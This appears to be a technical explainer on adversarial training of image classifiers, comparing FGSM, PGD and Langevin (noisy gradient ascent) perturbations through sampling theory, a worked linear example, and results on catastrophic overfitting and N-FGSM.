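# Adversarial training with Langevin perturbations: how noisy gradient ascent compares with FGSM and PGD

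## FGSM, PGD and Langevin updates: three ways to perturb a training input

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not change its prediction. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a probability for each of several labels. Such a network can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still mislabel an adversarial example, an altered copy that a person could not tell from the original. Adversarial training produces altered copies throughout training and fits the network to them using their correct labels.

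The two standard methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), use the gradient of the network's loss to search for the nearby input with the highest loss. Langevin methods also follow the gradient toward higher loss, but add random noise at every step. They aim to sample randomly from the many nearby inputs with high loss instead of finding the single worst one.

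### The min-max objective

Let x be an input, y its correct label and θ the weights of the network. The loss L(θ, x, y) grows as the network assigns less probability to y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. A perturbation δ is a change added to x, giving the perturbed input x + δ. No pixel value may change by more than the radius ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness. Each picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the allowed perturbations fill a cube in 3,072 dimensions.

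Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data. Training alternates between the two halves of this formula. The inner step holds the weights fixed and changes δ to raise the loss. The outer step holds δ fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss at x + δ, as in ordinary training. The outer step therefore ignores how the worst δ shifts when the weights move. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is continuously differentiable and δ is a true maximiser. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but they defended the procedure because the loss on perturbed inputs fell steadily when they ran it.

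Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after an attack has altered the inputs, and it means little unless the attack and its radius are named. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at radius 8/255 was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20). The gap between attacks was far wider in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021). A small network trained on FGSM perturbations of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, scored 98.1% against FGSM and 13.0% against ten-step PGD. Every robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the true worst case, and a weak attack can set that limit far too high.

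### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where they argued that networks behave in a nearly linear way around a given input. If the loss were exactly linear in δ, its maximum in the cube would be at the corner where each pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The sign of the gradient gives that direction, so FGSM needs only one gradient computation. This method finds the exact maximum for logistic regression and only approximates it for deep networks, but the resulting perturbations are often still damaging. At a radius of 0.25 on MNIST, they raised one network's error to 89.4%. Training the same kind of network with FGSM perturbations reduced that error to 17.9%.

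As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks with purely random perturbations, either adding +ε or −ε to each pixel or drawing uniformly between the two. The error on FGSM examples stayed high, at 86.2% and 90.4% respectively. The researchers explain that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, including the one in which the loss rises, so in many cases it hardly makes the input harder. Since noise without a gradient barely helped here, any benefit from a Langevin method has to come from combining the two.

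PGD replaces the single large step with several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient before each. It starts from a random point in the cube. After each step, it projects back into the cube by clipping every pixel's change to lie between −ε and ε. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps of size 2/255.

Below, L(δ) is short for L(θ, x + δ, y) with the weights fixed, ∇L is its gradient with respect to δ, η is the step size, and Π is the projection onto the cube.

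| Method | Inner update | Number of steps | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | δ = ε · sign(∇L(0)) | one | none |
| PGD | δ ← Π[ δ + η · sign(∇L(δ)) ] | several, often 7 to 20 | starting point only |
| Langevin | δ ← Π[ δ + η∇L(δ) + √(2ηT) ξ ] | several; many in theory | every step |

In the Langevin row, ξ is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian draws, one per pixel value, and T is a constant called the temperature. The noise added to each pixel in one step has variance 2ηT. (Adding noise once, before a single gradient step, is a different method.)

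PGD is already random, since it starts from a random point near the input. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test inputs. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the perturbations lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. At least on these networks, adding noise to escape a poor local maximum gains little, because the maxima that gradient steps can find are about equally high. PGD training also already covers a spread of different high-loss inputs, because each image gets a new random start on every pass through the data. The Langevin update adds control over that spread, because its long-run distribution has a formula.

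### Where the Gibbs distribution comes from

The formula is the Gibbs distribution, with density

p(δ) ∝ exp( L(δ)/T ) inside the cube, and zero outside.

The update leads to the Gibbs density because its two terms balance there. When many perturbations follow the update with very small steps, the gradient term moves them uphill, producing a flow of p∇L at each point, which is density times speed. The noise spreads them from denser regions to sparser ones, producing a flow of −T∇p. The density p stops changing when the two flows cancel everywhere, which requires T∇p = p∇L, or equivalently ∇ log p = ∇L/T. Integrating gives log p = L/T plus a constant, which is the Gibbs density. For this to work, the noise variance has to be 2ηT. If the variance shrank faster than the step size, the perturbations would pile up at maxima. Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec (2015), in *Sampling from a log-concave distribution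 with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo*, single out this matching of noise to step size as what separates the sampler from ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

Temperature sets how strongly the distribution favours high loss. Take two perturbations whose losses differ by 1. At T = 1 the worse one is 2.7 times as likely as the other; at T = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely. As T grows without limit the distribution becomes uniform over the cube, and training on it is training on random noise. As T falls to zero all the probability gathers at the worst perturbation, as Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, note when they set up their own Langevin method. Between the extremes lies a family of compromises between average and worst case. The soft maximum, T times the logarithm of the average of exp(L/T), puts a single number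 on each. (Papers often write β for 1/T, and Jagatap and colleagues call their β the temperature although it works the other way round.)

Setting T = 0 in the Langevin update removes the noise and leaves plain gradient ascent, which stops at whichever local maximum is uphill from the start. At a tiny positive T, however, the Gibbs distribution is concentrated around the global maximum. A sampler at a local maximum can get there only if noise carries it across the valleys between peaks, which takes longer at lower T.

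Even a temperature that looks small can keep Langevin samples well below the maximum loss. High-loss corners of a 3,072-dimensional cube take up very little of its volume, and where the samples fall depends on volume as well as loss. *Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-Convex Learning* (Lamperski, 2020) derives a bound which, restated for maximization, puts the average loss of exact Gibbs samples within nT·log(c/T) of the maximum, where n is the number of dimensions, c is a constant and T is the temperature, assumed to be below 1. With n = 3,072 and T = 0.001, the factor nT alone is about 3, which is more than the cross-entropy of 2.3 for a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes. This is an upper limit and the true shortfall may be much smaller, but the dependence on dimension means that a temperature that works on a low-dimensional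 toy problem can't be carried over.

### What projection and short runs do to the guarantee

The argument from flows assumed tiny steps, unlimited time and no walls. Actual inner loops have walls and take perhaps ten steps.

In principle, the boundary of the cube does the least harm. Bubeck and colleagues showed that projecting after each step approximates a diffusion that reflects off the boundary, and reflection keeps the same Gibbs distribution inside. *Reflected Anchored Langevin Algorithms* (2026) still describes discretising the reflected diffusion as a standard approach, and proposes a variant for densities with kinks. However, the approximation needs small steps. Clipping puts a pixel on a face of the cube, where the Gibbs distribution has zero probability. When η is a quarter of the radius, as in the usual PGD settings, a good share of the pixels can end up there.

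Running time is a harder problem. The guarantee of Bubeck and colleagues covers only log-concave densities, which here would mean a loss that is concave in δ, with a single peak. Even for the easiest target, the uniform distribution, their bound on the number of steps grows as n⁷R⁶, where R is the ratio of the radius of the smallest ball around the region to that of the largest ball inside it. For a cube, R is √n, so the bound grows as n¹⁰, which is nearly 10³⁵ for a CIFAR-10 picture, ignoring constants. This is a worst-case bound from a deliberately simple proof, not an estimate, and the sampler did far better in their experiments. Still, the theory provides little guidance on what to expect from ten steps.

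Lamperski extended the analysis to losses with many hills, provided the gradient doesn't change too abruptly. *Accelerating Constrained Sampling* (2025) places that result in a line of work that has since focused on speeding up the sampler, for instance by adding a rotation to the dynamics. In Lamperski's theorem, the distance between the sampler's distribution and the Gibbs distribution has two parts. One shrinks exponentially as the step size times the number of steps grows. The other shrinks only as roughly the fourth root of the step size, so a fixed, coarse step leaves an error that running more steps doesn't remove.

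How quickly the first part shrinks depends on D²ℓ/T, where D is the diameter of the region and ℓ is the largest rate at which the gradient can change. Below 8, convergence is fast. Above it, the guaranteed rate falls off exponentially as T drops. For the CIFAR-10 cube D² is about 12, so the fast regime needs T above roughly 1.5ℓ. At such temperatures the curvature of the loss can shift its value by less than T anywhere in the cube, which means the Gibbs density is nearly the one a straight-line loss would give. The temperatures at which the shape of the loss matters most are the ones for which the theory promises least. (Strictly, networks built from the common ReLU unit have kinks where the gradient jumps, and fall outside the theorem altogether.)

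Samplers in statistics often add a correction that the methods here leave out. After each move, they compute how probable the new point is relative to the old one, and sometimes reject the move. This Metropolis–Hastings step makes the target distribution exactly stationary even when the steps are coarse, though the sampler still takes time to reach it. Without the correction, the step size biases the result. For a single input, the correction would add little computation, since the next step needs the loss and gradient at the new point anyway. But with thousands of pixels, some are always near a face of the cube, so almost any sizeable move leaves the region, and a sampler that rejected such moves would hardly go anywhere.

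A ten-step Langevin loop performs noisy gradient ascent from its starting point, but no theorem supports treating the result as even an approximate sample from the Gibbs distribution. Training on it may still be useful, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### The name SGLD

Many papers in this area call their inner loop stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), but the original SGLD method samples model weights instead of perturbing inputs. Welling and Teh (2011) developed it in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* to sample weights from their posterior distribution, which describes how plausible different weights are given the data. The exact gradient for that problem is a sum over the whole dataset. They estimated it from a small random batch, which is why the name includes "stochastic gradient".

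Welling and Teh's update therefore has two sources of randomness, the choice of batch and the added Gaussian noise. The variance from the batch shrinks with the square of the step size, while the variance of the added noise shrinks only in proportion to the step size. They let the step size fall towards zero, so the added noise eventually dominates and the method turns from optimisation into sampling. The rejection rate of a Metropolis–Hastings correction also falls to zero as the steps shrink, so they could skip the correction, which would have needed a pass over the whole dataset each time. Their simplest demonstration sampled two parameters in a million steps, using 100 data points one at a time and sweeping through them 10,000 times.

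Almost none of this applies to perturbing an input. The weights are fixed during the inner loop, and the loss at one perturbed input depends on that input alone, so backpropagation gives its gradient exactly. Jagatap and colleagues justify the name SGLD by noting that they process the training data in batches, but batching only determines which inputs are updated at a given moment. It doesn't add noise to any input's gradient, unless the network has layers such as batch normalisation that mix the examples in a batch. Most methods called SGLD in adversarial training are plain Langevin sampling over inputs, usually with a constant step size and a handful of steps. The only noise is what the update adds deliberately, and because the step size usually doesn't shrink, the error from omitting the Metropolis–Hastings correction doesn't vanish.

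### Signed and raw gradients

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient coordinate, while the Langevin update uses the raw gradient. Mądry and colleagues said they used the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose. With the sign, every pixel moves by exactly η, however steep or flat the loss is.

Raw gradients with respect to pixels are tiny, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, searched over raw step sizes from 1 to tens of thousands, whereas signed steps needed at most twice the radius. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, seven signed steps pushed 86.9% of pixels to the boundary of the cube and left a robust accuracy of 43.19%. Seven raw steps pushed 59.1% there and left 44.54%, a slightly weaker attack, although the raw attack was stronger after one step. Yang and colleagues attributed its later disadvantage to clipping, which discards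 the size of the gradient at every step. When they kept an unclipped copy of δ between steps, raw gradients gave a slightly stronger attack than signed ones, with a robust accuracy of 42.88%.

Choosing between raw and signed gradients changes an attack's result by only about a point, but in a Langevin method it determines how large the noise is relative to the gradient step. A raw step moves a pixel with gradient g by η|g|, a signed step moves it by η, and both add noise of typical size √(2ηT). Suppose g is 0.0001 and we want each gradient step to move the pixel by 2/255, or about 0.008. With signed steps, η is 0.008, and at T = 0.001 the noise is about half the size of the gradient step. With raw steps, η has to be about 78, and at the same temperature the noise is fifty times the gradient step and more than ten times the perturbation radius. Clipping would then put over nine in ten pixels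 at a random end of their allowed range. T would have to be about 0.0000004 for the noise to match the gradient step.

Temperatures from signed and raw-gradient methods are thus not on the same scale, even when both papers write T. They also differ in meaning, because the Gibbs argument requires each step, apart from the noise, to follow ∇L. A vector of signs is generally not the gradient of the loss, so a signed update with noise settles into a different distribution.

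Robey and colleagues give two versions of the Langevin update. Their algorithm adds noise to a raw gradient step, while the formula in their text adds it to the gradient inside the sign. In that formula, each pixel moves by exactly η, and the noise matters only where it is large enough to flip the sign. The noise also shrinks relative to the gradient as η decreases, so with smaller steps the method approaches ordinary signed ascent instead of sampling from a Gibbs distribution. On CIFAR-10 they set the noise coefficient √(2ηT) to 0.0001, and an ordinary PGD step of 2/255 is nearly eighty times that.

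## A worked example: what each method finds when the loss is linear

When the loss is linear in the perturbation, pencil and paper give the exact answer for FGSM, PGD and an ideal Langevin sampler alike. Suppose that inside the cube |δᵢ| ≤ ε the loss is

L(δ) = L(0) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. The FGSM perturbation, δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), is then the exact maximum, at a corner of the cube, and it raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). PGD climbs to the same corner, as long as it has enough steps to cross the cube, and gains nothing over FGSM by doing so.

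Samples from the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(L/T), fall short of the corner by an amount that depends on the temperature T. The numbers below are calculated for this idealised loss, not measured on a network.

### The Gibbs average for one pixel

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the Gibbs density splits into one factor per pixel and the pixels vary independently. Let s be a pixel's position on a scale from −1, the wrong end of its range, to +1, the end that FGSM chooses. Let a = |gᵢ|ε/T, which compares the most that this pixel can add to the loss with the temperature. The density of s is then proportional to exp(as). Its integral from −1 to 1 is 2 sinh(a)/a, and differentiating the logarithm of that integral with respect to a gives the average position:

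average of s = coth(a) − 1/a.

The pixel adds |gᵢ|ε · s to the loss, so the same expression is also the average fraction of its maximum gain that the pixel achieves. This fraction is 0.31 at a = 1, 0.80 at a = 5 and 0.95 at a = 20. Physicists call the expression the Langevin function, after the same Paul Langevin, who used it to describe magnetism.

For small a the fraction is close to a/3, so a pixel whose possible gain is well below the temperature moves almost at random. For large a the fraction is close to 1 − 1/a, so the pixel's gain falls short of its maximum by about |gᵢ|ε/a, which equals T. This shortfall doesn't depend on how steep the pixel is, so n steep pixels have a total shortfall of about nT.

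### A CIFAR-10 picture

Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, the loss has a gradient of the same size for each one, and an FGSM perturbation with radius 8/255 raises the loss by 5. With cross-entropy, that rise divides the probability of the correct label by about 150. Each pixel value can contribute at most 5/3,072, or about 0.0016, to the rise.

At T = 1, a is also 0.0016. The average Gibbs sample raises the loss by 0.003, about 0.05% of the possible gain. Uniform random noise doesn't change the loss on average, but a single draw typically raises or lowers it by about 0.05, which is about 20 times the sampler's average gain.

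Reaching 80% of the maximum gain takes a = 5, which means T = 1/3,072, or about 0.0003. (Jagatap and colleagues write the noise in their updates with a coefficient whose square is T, so their coefficient would be about 0.018.) At that temperature, about 20 of the 3,072 pixels are perturbed in the direction that lowers the loss. A typical draw raises the loss by 4.00, give or take 0.02. The draws differ mainly in which pixels fall short of the full perturbation, and two independent draws point about 20 degrees apart.

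The required temperature falls as the input dimension grows. If FGSM still gains 5 but the input has n equally important values, the sampler reaches 80% of that gain at T = 1/n. T is 0.5 for an input with two values, 0.0013 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit, and 0.000007 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

The pattern is due to volume. Perturbations that gain at least 4 fill 2% of the square when there are two values, but only about one part in 10¹⁷⁴⁰ of the cube when there are 3,072. In the cube, the Gibbs density has to be steep enough for that small region to outweigh the rest.

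A chain with coarse steps ends up nearer the corner than the Gibbs distribution does. If each gradient step moves a pixel by a quarter of the radius, as in PGD, and T is 1/3,072, the noise in one step has a standard deviation of about a third of the radius, and clipping leaves many pixels exactly on a face of the cube. In the long run, this chain averages about 93% of the maximum gain, compared with 80% for the Gibbs distribution. The error from coarse steps makes the perturbed inputs harder, but it also makes the chain less like the sampler in the theory.

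### Crossing between two peaks

A linear loss has only one peak, so it can't test the usual argument that noise carries the search out of a poor local maximum. To test that, let the loss be the larger of two linear functions with the same gradient sizes as before but independent signs. Each function gains 5 at the corner that maximizes it, and the two corners agree on about half of the pixels. A path between the corners has to move the other pixels across the cube, and the gain drops to 2.5 halfway.

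The barrier height h is the drop from a peak to the highest pass that leads to the other peak, so here h = 2.5. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) surveys proven results on how long noise takes to carry a particle over such a barrier. The average time grows as exp(h/T), which chemists call Arrhenius' law. The chance of crossing within a given short time therefore scales as exp(−h/T).

The table compares this factor, for a barrier of just 0.01, with the average gain that a Gibbs sample achieves on the linear loss.

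| Temperature | Average gain in loss (maximum 5) | exp(−h/T) for h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0003 (1/3,072) | 4.0 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.0001 | 4.7 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

In high dimension, noise small enough to keep the loss high is too small to move the perturbation between peaks. At the temperature that keeps 80% of the gain, a barrier of one five-hundredth of the FGSM gain stops a chain, even one that runs for ten million steps. At temperatures high enough for the chain to cross freely, its samples lose nearly all of the gain.

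The barrier of 2.5 in the two-peak example somewhat overstates the difficulty of crossing between the peaks. On the pass between them, the pixels on which the corners disagree can take any values that balance out, which leaves far more room than there is near a corner. Accounting for that room lowers the effective barrier at T = 1/3,072 to about 1.35, which is still more than four thousand times the temperature. The effective barrier doesn't fall to three times the temperature until T reaches about 0.015, where the average gain is only 0.18.

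Theory for sampling network weights shows the same scaling. *Local Optimality and Generalization Guarantees for the Langevin Algorithm via Empirical Metastability* (Tzen, Liang and Raginsky, 2018) studies the discrete Langevin algorithm on smooth losses with many local optima. It proves that, with high probability, a chain either moves away from a given optimum within a short time or settles near it for a time that can be exponential in the dimension. The proof requires 1/T to be at least of the order of the dimension, which is also the condition for keeping the loss high in the linear example.

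Noise can still help with very small bumps. *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) proves that, although an exponentially long mixing time is unavoidable in general, the algorithm can escape shallow local minima where plain gradient descent would get stuck. These are minima that a slight change to the function would remove. At T = 1/3,072, a shallow minimum has a barrier of perhaps 0.001. If the loss over the cube has many ripples of that size, a little noise could carry the search past them.

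### Random restarts of PGD

Restarting PGD from a new random point takes much less computation to reach other peaks. In the two-peak example, a random start leads to each corner with probability one half, so five starts miss a given corner about 3% of the time. At ten steps each, five starts take 50 gradient computations. Restarts also produce more varied perturbations. Two Gibbs draws from the same peak are 20 degrees apart, whereas Mądry and colleagues found angles close to 90 degrees between the results of different starts.

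At low temperature, even a perfect sampler wouldn't match the variety that restarts give. If one of two equally broad peaks is higher by 0.01, the Gibbs distribution at T = 1/3,072 gives the higher peak 20 trillion times the weight of the other. How often restarts reach each peak depends on how much of the cube gradient ascent leads to it from, not on small differences in height.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes PGD with random restarts as sampling from an implicit adversarial distribution, and uses the same symbol for that distribution as for the Gibbs distribution its Langevin sampler targets. The analogy is loose, because on a linear loss every restart ends at the same corner, which has zero probability under the Gibbs distribution. On a loss with several peaks, the two procedures weight the peaks differently.

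### Where the linear picture may mislead

Real gradients are uneven, and equal gradients are the worst case for the sampler. If a tenth of the pixels provided the whole gain of 5, each could contribute ten times as much, and the sampler could reach 80% of the gain at T = 0.003. The effective dimension is roughly the number of pixels whose possible gain exceeds the temperature. In this example, uneven gradients allow a temperature ten times higher, but a barrier of 0.01 would still be three times that temperature.

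The loss is also curved. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measures the loss of several models along the direction of a five-step PGD attack. Robust training improved a normalised measure of curvature by more than three orders of magnitude, so the linear approximation fits robust networks best. But even in those networks, the loss and the size of its gradient rose significantly along the attack direction.

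If the loss steepens toward the corner, the shortfall in loss for samples near the corner is still T per pixel, because it doesn't depend on the slope. But the sampler could spend its time in the flat middle of the cube, where most of the volume is, even at a temperature low enough to keep it near the corner once it got there. PGD avoids this problem because it takes full-sized steps in the direction of the corner even when the gradient is small.

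Barrier height alone is an unreliable guide to waiting time when barriers are low. Kramers' law refines Arrhenius' law by multiplying the exponential by a factor that compares the curvature at the pass with the curvature at the peak, and Berglund notes that a broader pass shortens the wait. This correction is modest in one dimension, but with 3,072 dimensions, a pass where the loss curves 2% less in every direction shortens the wait by a factor of about e³¹, which cancels the effect of a barrier of 0.01. A pass with 2% more curvature roughly squares the factor by which that barrier lengthens the wait. The law also assumes weak noise and a smooth landscape without walls, so it gives only rough estimates for a clipped ten-step chain.

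Breadth matters for peaks as well as for passes. At T = 1/3,072, a corner where the loss is 0.01 lower than at its rival has the same Gibbs weight if the loss around it falls off 1% more gently in every pixel. An ideal sampler would therefore sample broad regions of high loss more often than narrow ones where the loss is slightly higher. PGD doesn't account for breadth in this way, although more of its random starts may end up at a broad peak. Experiments are needed to show whether training on broad peaks makes a better classifier, and a short chain that stays at its first peak can't test this.

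### The soft maximum

Langevin training has an exact objective if its samples are ideal. For one input, the soft maximum is

S(θ) = T · log( average of exp( L(θ, x + δ, y)/T ) ),

where the average runs uniformly over all δ in the cube. Differentiating with respect to the weights brings down a factor 1/T, which cancels the T in front:

∇S = average of [ exp(L/T) · ∇L ] ÷ average of [ exp(L/T) ].

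Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, not the input. The right-hand side averages ∇L over perturbations, weighting each in proportion to exp(L/T), so it is the average of ∇L over Gibbs samples. Suppose each outer step draws one Gibbs sample, holds it fixed and takes a gradient step on the weights to lower the loss there. On average, that step descends the gradient of the soft maximum, so training on ideal Langevin samples is stochastic gradient descent on the soft maximum.

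The average loss over Gibbs samples is a different objective from the soft maximum. Its gradient has a second term, the covariance between L and ∇L divided by T, because changing the weights also shifts the Gibbs distribution. An outer step that holds the sample fixed omits this term. In the linear example at T = 1/3,072, the average loss over Gibbs samples rises by 4.0, while the soft maximum rises by 2.7.

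The same formula has older names. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, call it a tilted loss and trace its use in statistics, information theory and optimisation. They average over the examples in a dataset instead of the perturbations of one example, so their temperature controls how much training concentrates on hard examples. Writers on risk use the name "entropic risk" for the version with a true expectation, and *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) attributes it to Howard and Matheson in 1972.

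Zhang and colleagues proved the gradient identity for perturbations, with a Gaussian average centred on the image in place of the uniform average. They assume that the Langevin sampler is exact.

Li and colleagues also give a formula for the soft maximum in which an adversary chooses a distribution of perturbations to maximize the average loss minus a penalty. The penalty is T times the distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform noise, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The adversary's best choice is the Gibbs distribution, and the resulting value is the soft maximum. In the linear example, the adversary raises the average loss by 4.0 and the penalty is 1.3, which leaves 2.7. A single worst-case perturbation would raise the loss by the full 5, but putting all the probability on one point makes the penalty infinite at any positive temperature.

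As T grows, the penalty dominates and the soft maximum approaches the average loss over the cube, which is the objective of training on random noise (noise augmentation). When T is large but finite, the soft maximum is close to the average loss plus the variance of the loss divided by 2T. In the linear example at T = 1, the variance term is 0.0014.

As T falls to zero, the soft maximum rises steadily to the maximum loss, which is PGD's target. In this limit, the gradient formula reduces to Danskin's theorem if there is a single worst perturbation. At positive temperature, the worst perturbation need not be unique, but the samples must be exact.

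When the loss is linear, the soft maximum at high temperature adds about ε²(g₁² + … + gₙ²)/(6T) to it, a penalty on squared gradients. At zero temperature it adds ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), the same gain as FGSM. The squared penalty acts mainly on the few pixels with steep gradients, while the absolute-value penalty acts equally on every pixel whose gradient isn't zero. Lowering the temperature therefore changes which gradients training penalises most, as well as how strongly it penalises them.

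*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) uses the soft maximum over the allowed perturbations to train mixtures of classifiers. It bounds the gap between the soft maximum and the true maximum by 2T·|log C| + β, where C is the smallest share of the allowed region occupied by perturbations whose loss is within β of the maximum. The bound grows with dimension because C usually shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. For the linear CIFAR-10 example with T = 1/3,072 and β = 1, the bound is 3.6 and the actual gap is 2.3.

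Meunier and colleagues estimated the soft maximum by averaging exp(L/T) over uniformly drawn perturbations rather than using Langevin steps. This worked on a problem with two-dimensional inputs. With 3,072 dimensions, the best of 1,000 uniform draws would raise the linear loss by about 0.17 out of a possible 5, so the estimate would miss nearly all the high-loss perturbations that dominate the soft maximum at low temperature. For their CIFAR-10 experiments, they switched to a heuristic that trained on ten-step PGD perturbations.

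Another way to move between the average and the worst case is to measure the probability that a perturbation causes an error, instead of weighting perturbations by loss. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) does this for perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution, such as the uniform one, and argues that adversarial training overcompensates for rare events. Because CIFAR-10 images have so many dimensions, 99% of uniform perturbations raise the linear loss by less than 0.12. A model can therefore do well on nearly all of them and still fail at the corner that FGSM finds in one step.

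## Noise added once before a single gradient step

The simplest way to combine noise with a gradient is to add random noise to the input once and take a single FGSM step from the noisy input. This takes no more computation than FGSM. Researchers turned to it because plain FGSM training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly drops to near zero partway through training, although the model remains robust to FGSM.

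### Where the noise goes

Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed FGSM with random start in 2020. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) gives its steps for a radius of 8/255. The method adds uniform random noise between −8/255 and 8/255 to each pixel value. It computes the loss gradient at this noisy image, moves every pixel value by 10/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the total change to the radius. The outer step then trains the model on the resulting image.

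Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, drew the same noise but took a step of exactly ε and dropped the clipping. Plain FGSM only reaches corners of the cube, and they argued that a network can overfit to such a narrow set of perturbations. Moving a full ε from the noisy image makes the perturbed inputs much more varied.

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, doubled the noise and called the result N-FGSM. They regard the noise as data augmentation, meaning that the noisy image is the training example and FGSM attacks that example. On this view, there is no reason to keep the noise inside the cube or to clip around the clean image.

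All these methods compute u + η · sign(∇L(u)), where u is the noise and η is the step size. The table's last column gives the root-mean-square length of the final perturbation, calculated from the settings.

| Method | Noise per pixel value | Step size | Clipping to the cube | Length relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | ε | not needed | 1 |
| FGSM with random start | uniform, −ε to ε | 1.25ε | yes | 0.89 |
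| Schwinn and colleagues | uniform, −ε to ε | ε | no | 1.15 |
| N-FGSM | uniform, −2ε to 2ε | ε | no | 1.53 |

Half of N-FGSM's pixel changes exceed the radius. On a linear loss, the noise averages out, so the perturbation raises the loss as much as FGSM does on average. Clipping the perturbation to the radius would halve that average increase. In training at 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that clipping lowered robust accuracy, more so with stronger noise.

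### How catastrophic overfitting develops

A single large step finds high loss only if the loss keeps rising along the whole step. Teymourian and colleagues describe how this condition fails during FGSM training. Early on, the loss is nearly linear around each image, and accuracy against FGSM is close to accuracy against PGD. Shortly before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to bend around the clean image and its FGSM counterpart, and a region of high loss forms between them. FGSM's single step passes over this region to a point where the loss is low again, while PGD's smaller steps find the region.

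After the collapse, a weaker FGSM attack can do more damage than a stronger one. One collapsed CIFAR-10 network was 38% accurate against FGSM at a radius of 3/255 and 91% accurate at 5/255, while PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.2% or less at both radii. Teymourian and colleagues call this pattern epsilon overfitting, because the network resists perturbations of particular sizes and fails on others.

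The problem is self-reinforcing because once FGSM overshoots, the outer step trains on inputs that are no longer hard, and some are even easier than the clean image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that before the collapse, a few examples appear whose loss falls after the attack step. However, these examples are a poor early warning. Teymourian and colleagues found that their share of the batch began to change only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had diverged.

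Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Between two consecutive saves, robust accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to zero. Robust accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86%, so testing with that attack alone would have hidden the failure. Closer tracking showed that the two directions began to drift apart 200 to 300 batches before the drop. That is less than one pass through the data, so logging once per pass gives no reliable warning.

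Pan also suggests that training doesn't recover because the training loss does almost nothing to pull the weights back. A running average of the weights stayed robust through the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness.

### N-FGSM against GradAlign and PGD-10

When N-FGSM appeared, the main alternative to noise was GradAlign, a penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced in 2020. It closely aligns the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point, which keeps the loss close to linear. Minimising the penalty requires backpropagation through a gradient, which triples the computation needed for FGSM training.

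de Jorge and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and 30 passes through the data. They tested each model at its training radius, against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets, averaged over three runs. Cost is the number of forward-and-backward passes per batch, including the one that updates the weights.

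| Method | Cost | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 67.1 (88.8) | 0.0 (86.4) | 0.0 (80.6) | 0.0 (77.1) |
| FGSM with random start | 2 | 66.1 (89.7) | 46.1 (84.1) | 0.0 (65.2) | 0.0 (76.7) |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 67.1 (88.4) | 48.1 (80.6) | 36.4 (71.5) | 27.7 (63.2) |
| GradAlign | about 6 | 67.1 (88.8) | 48.1 (81.9) | 34.5 (73.3) | 26.6 (61.3) |
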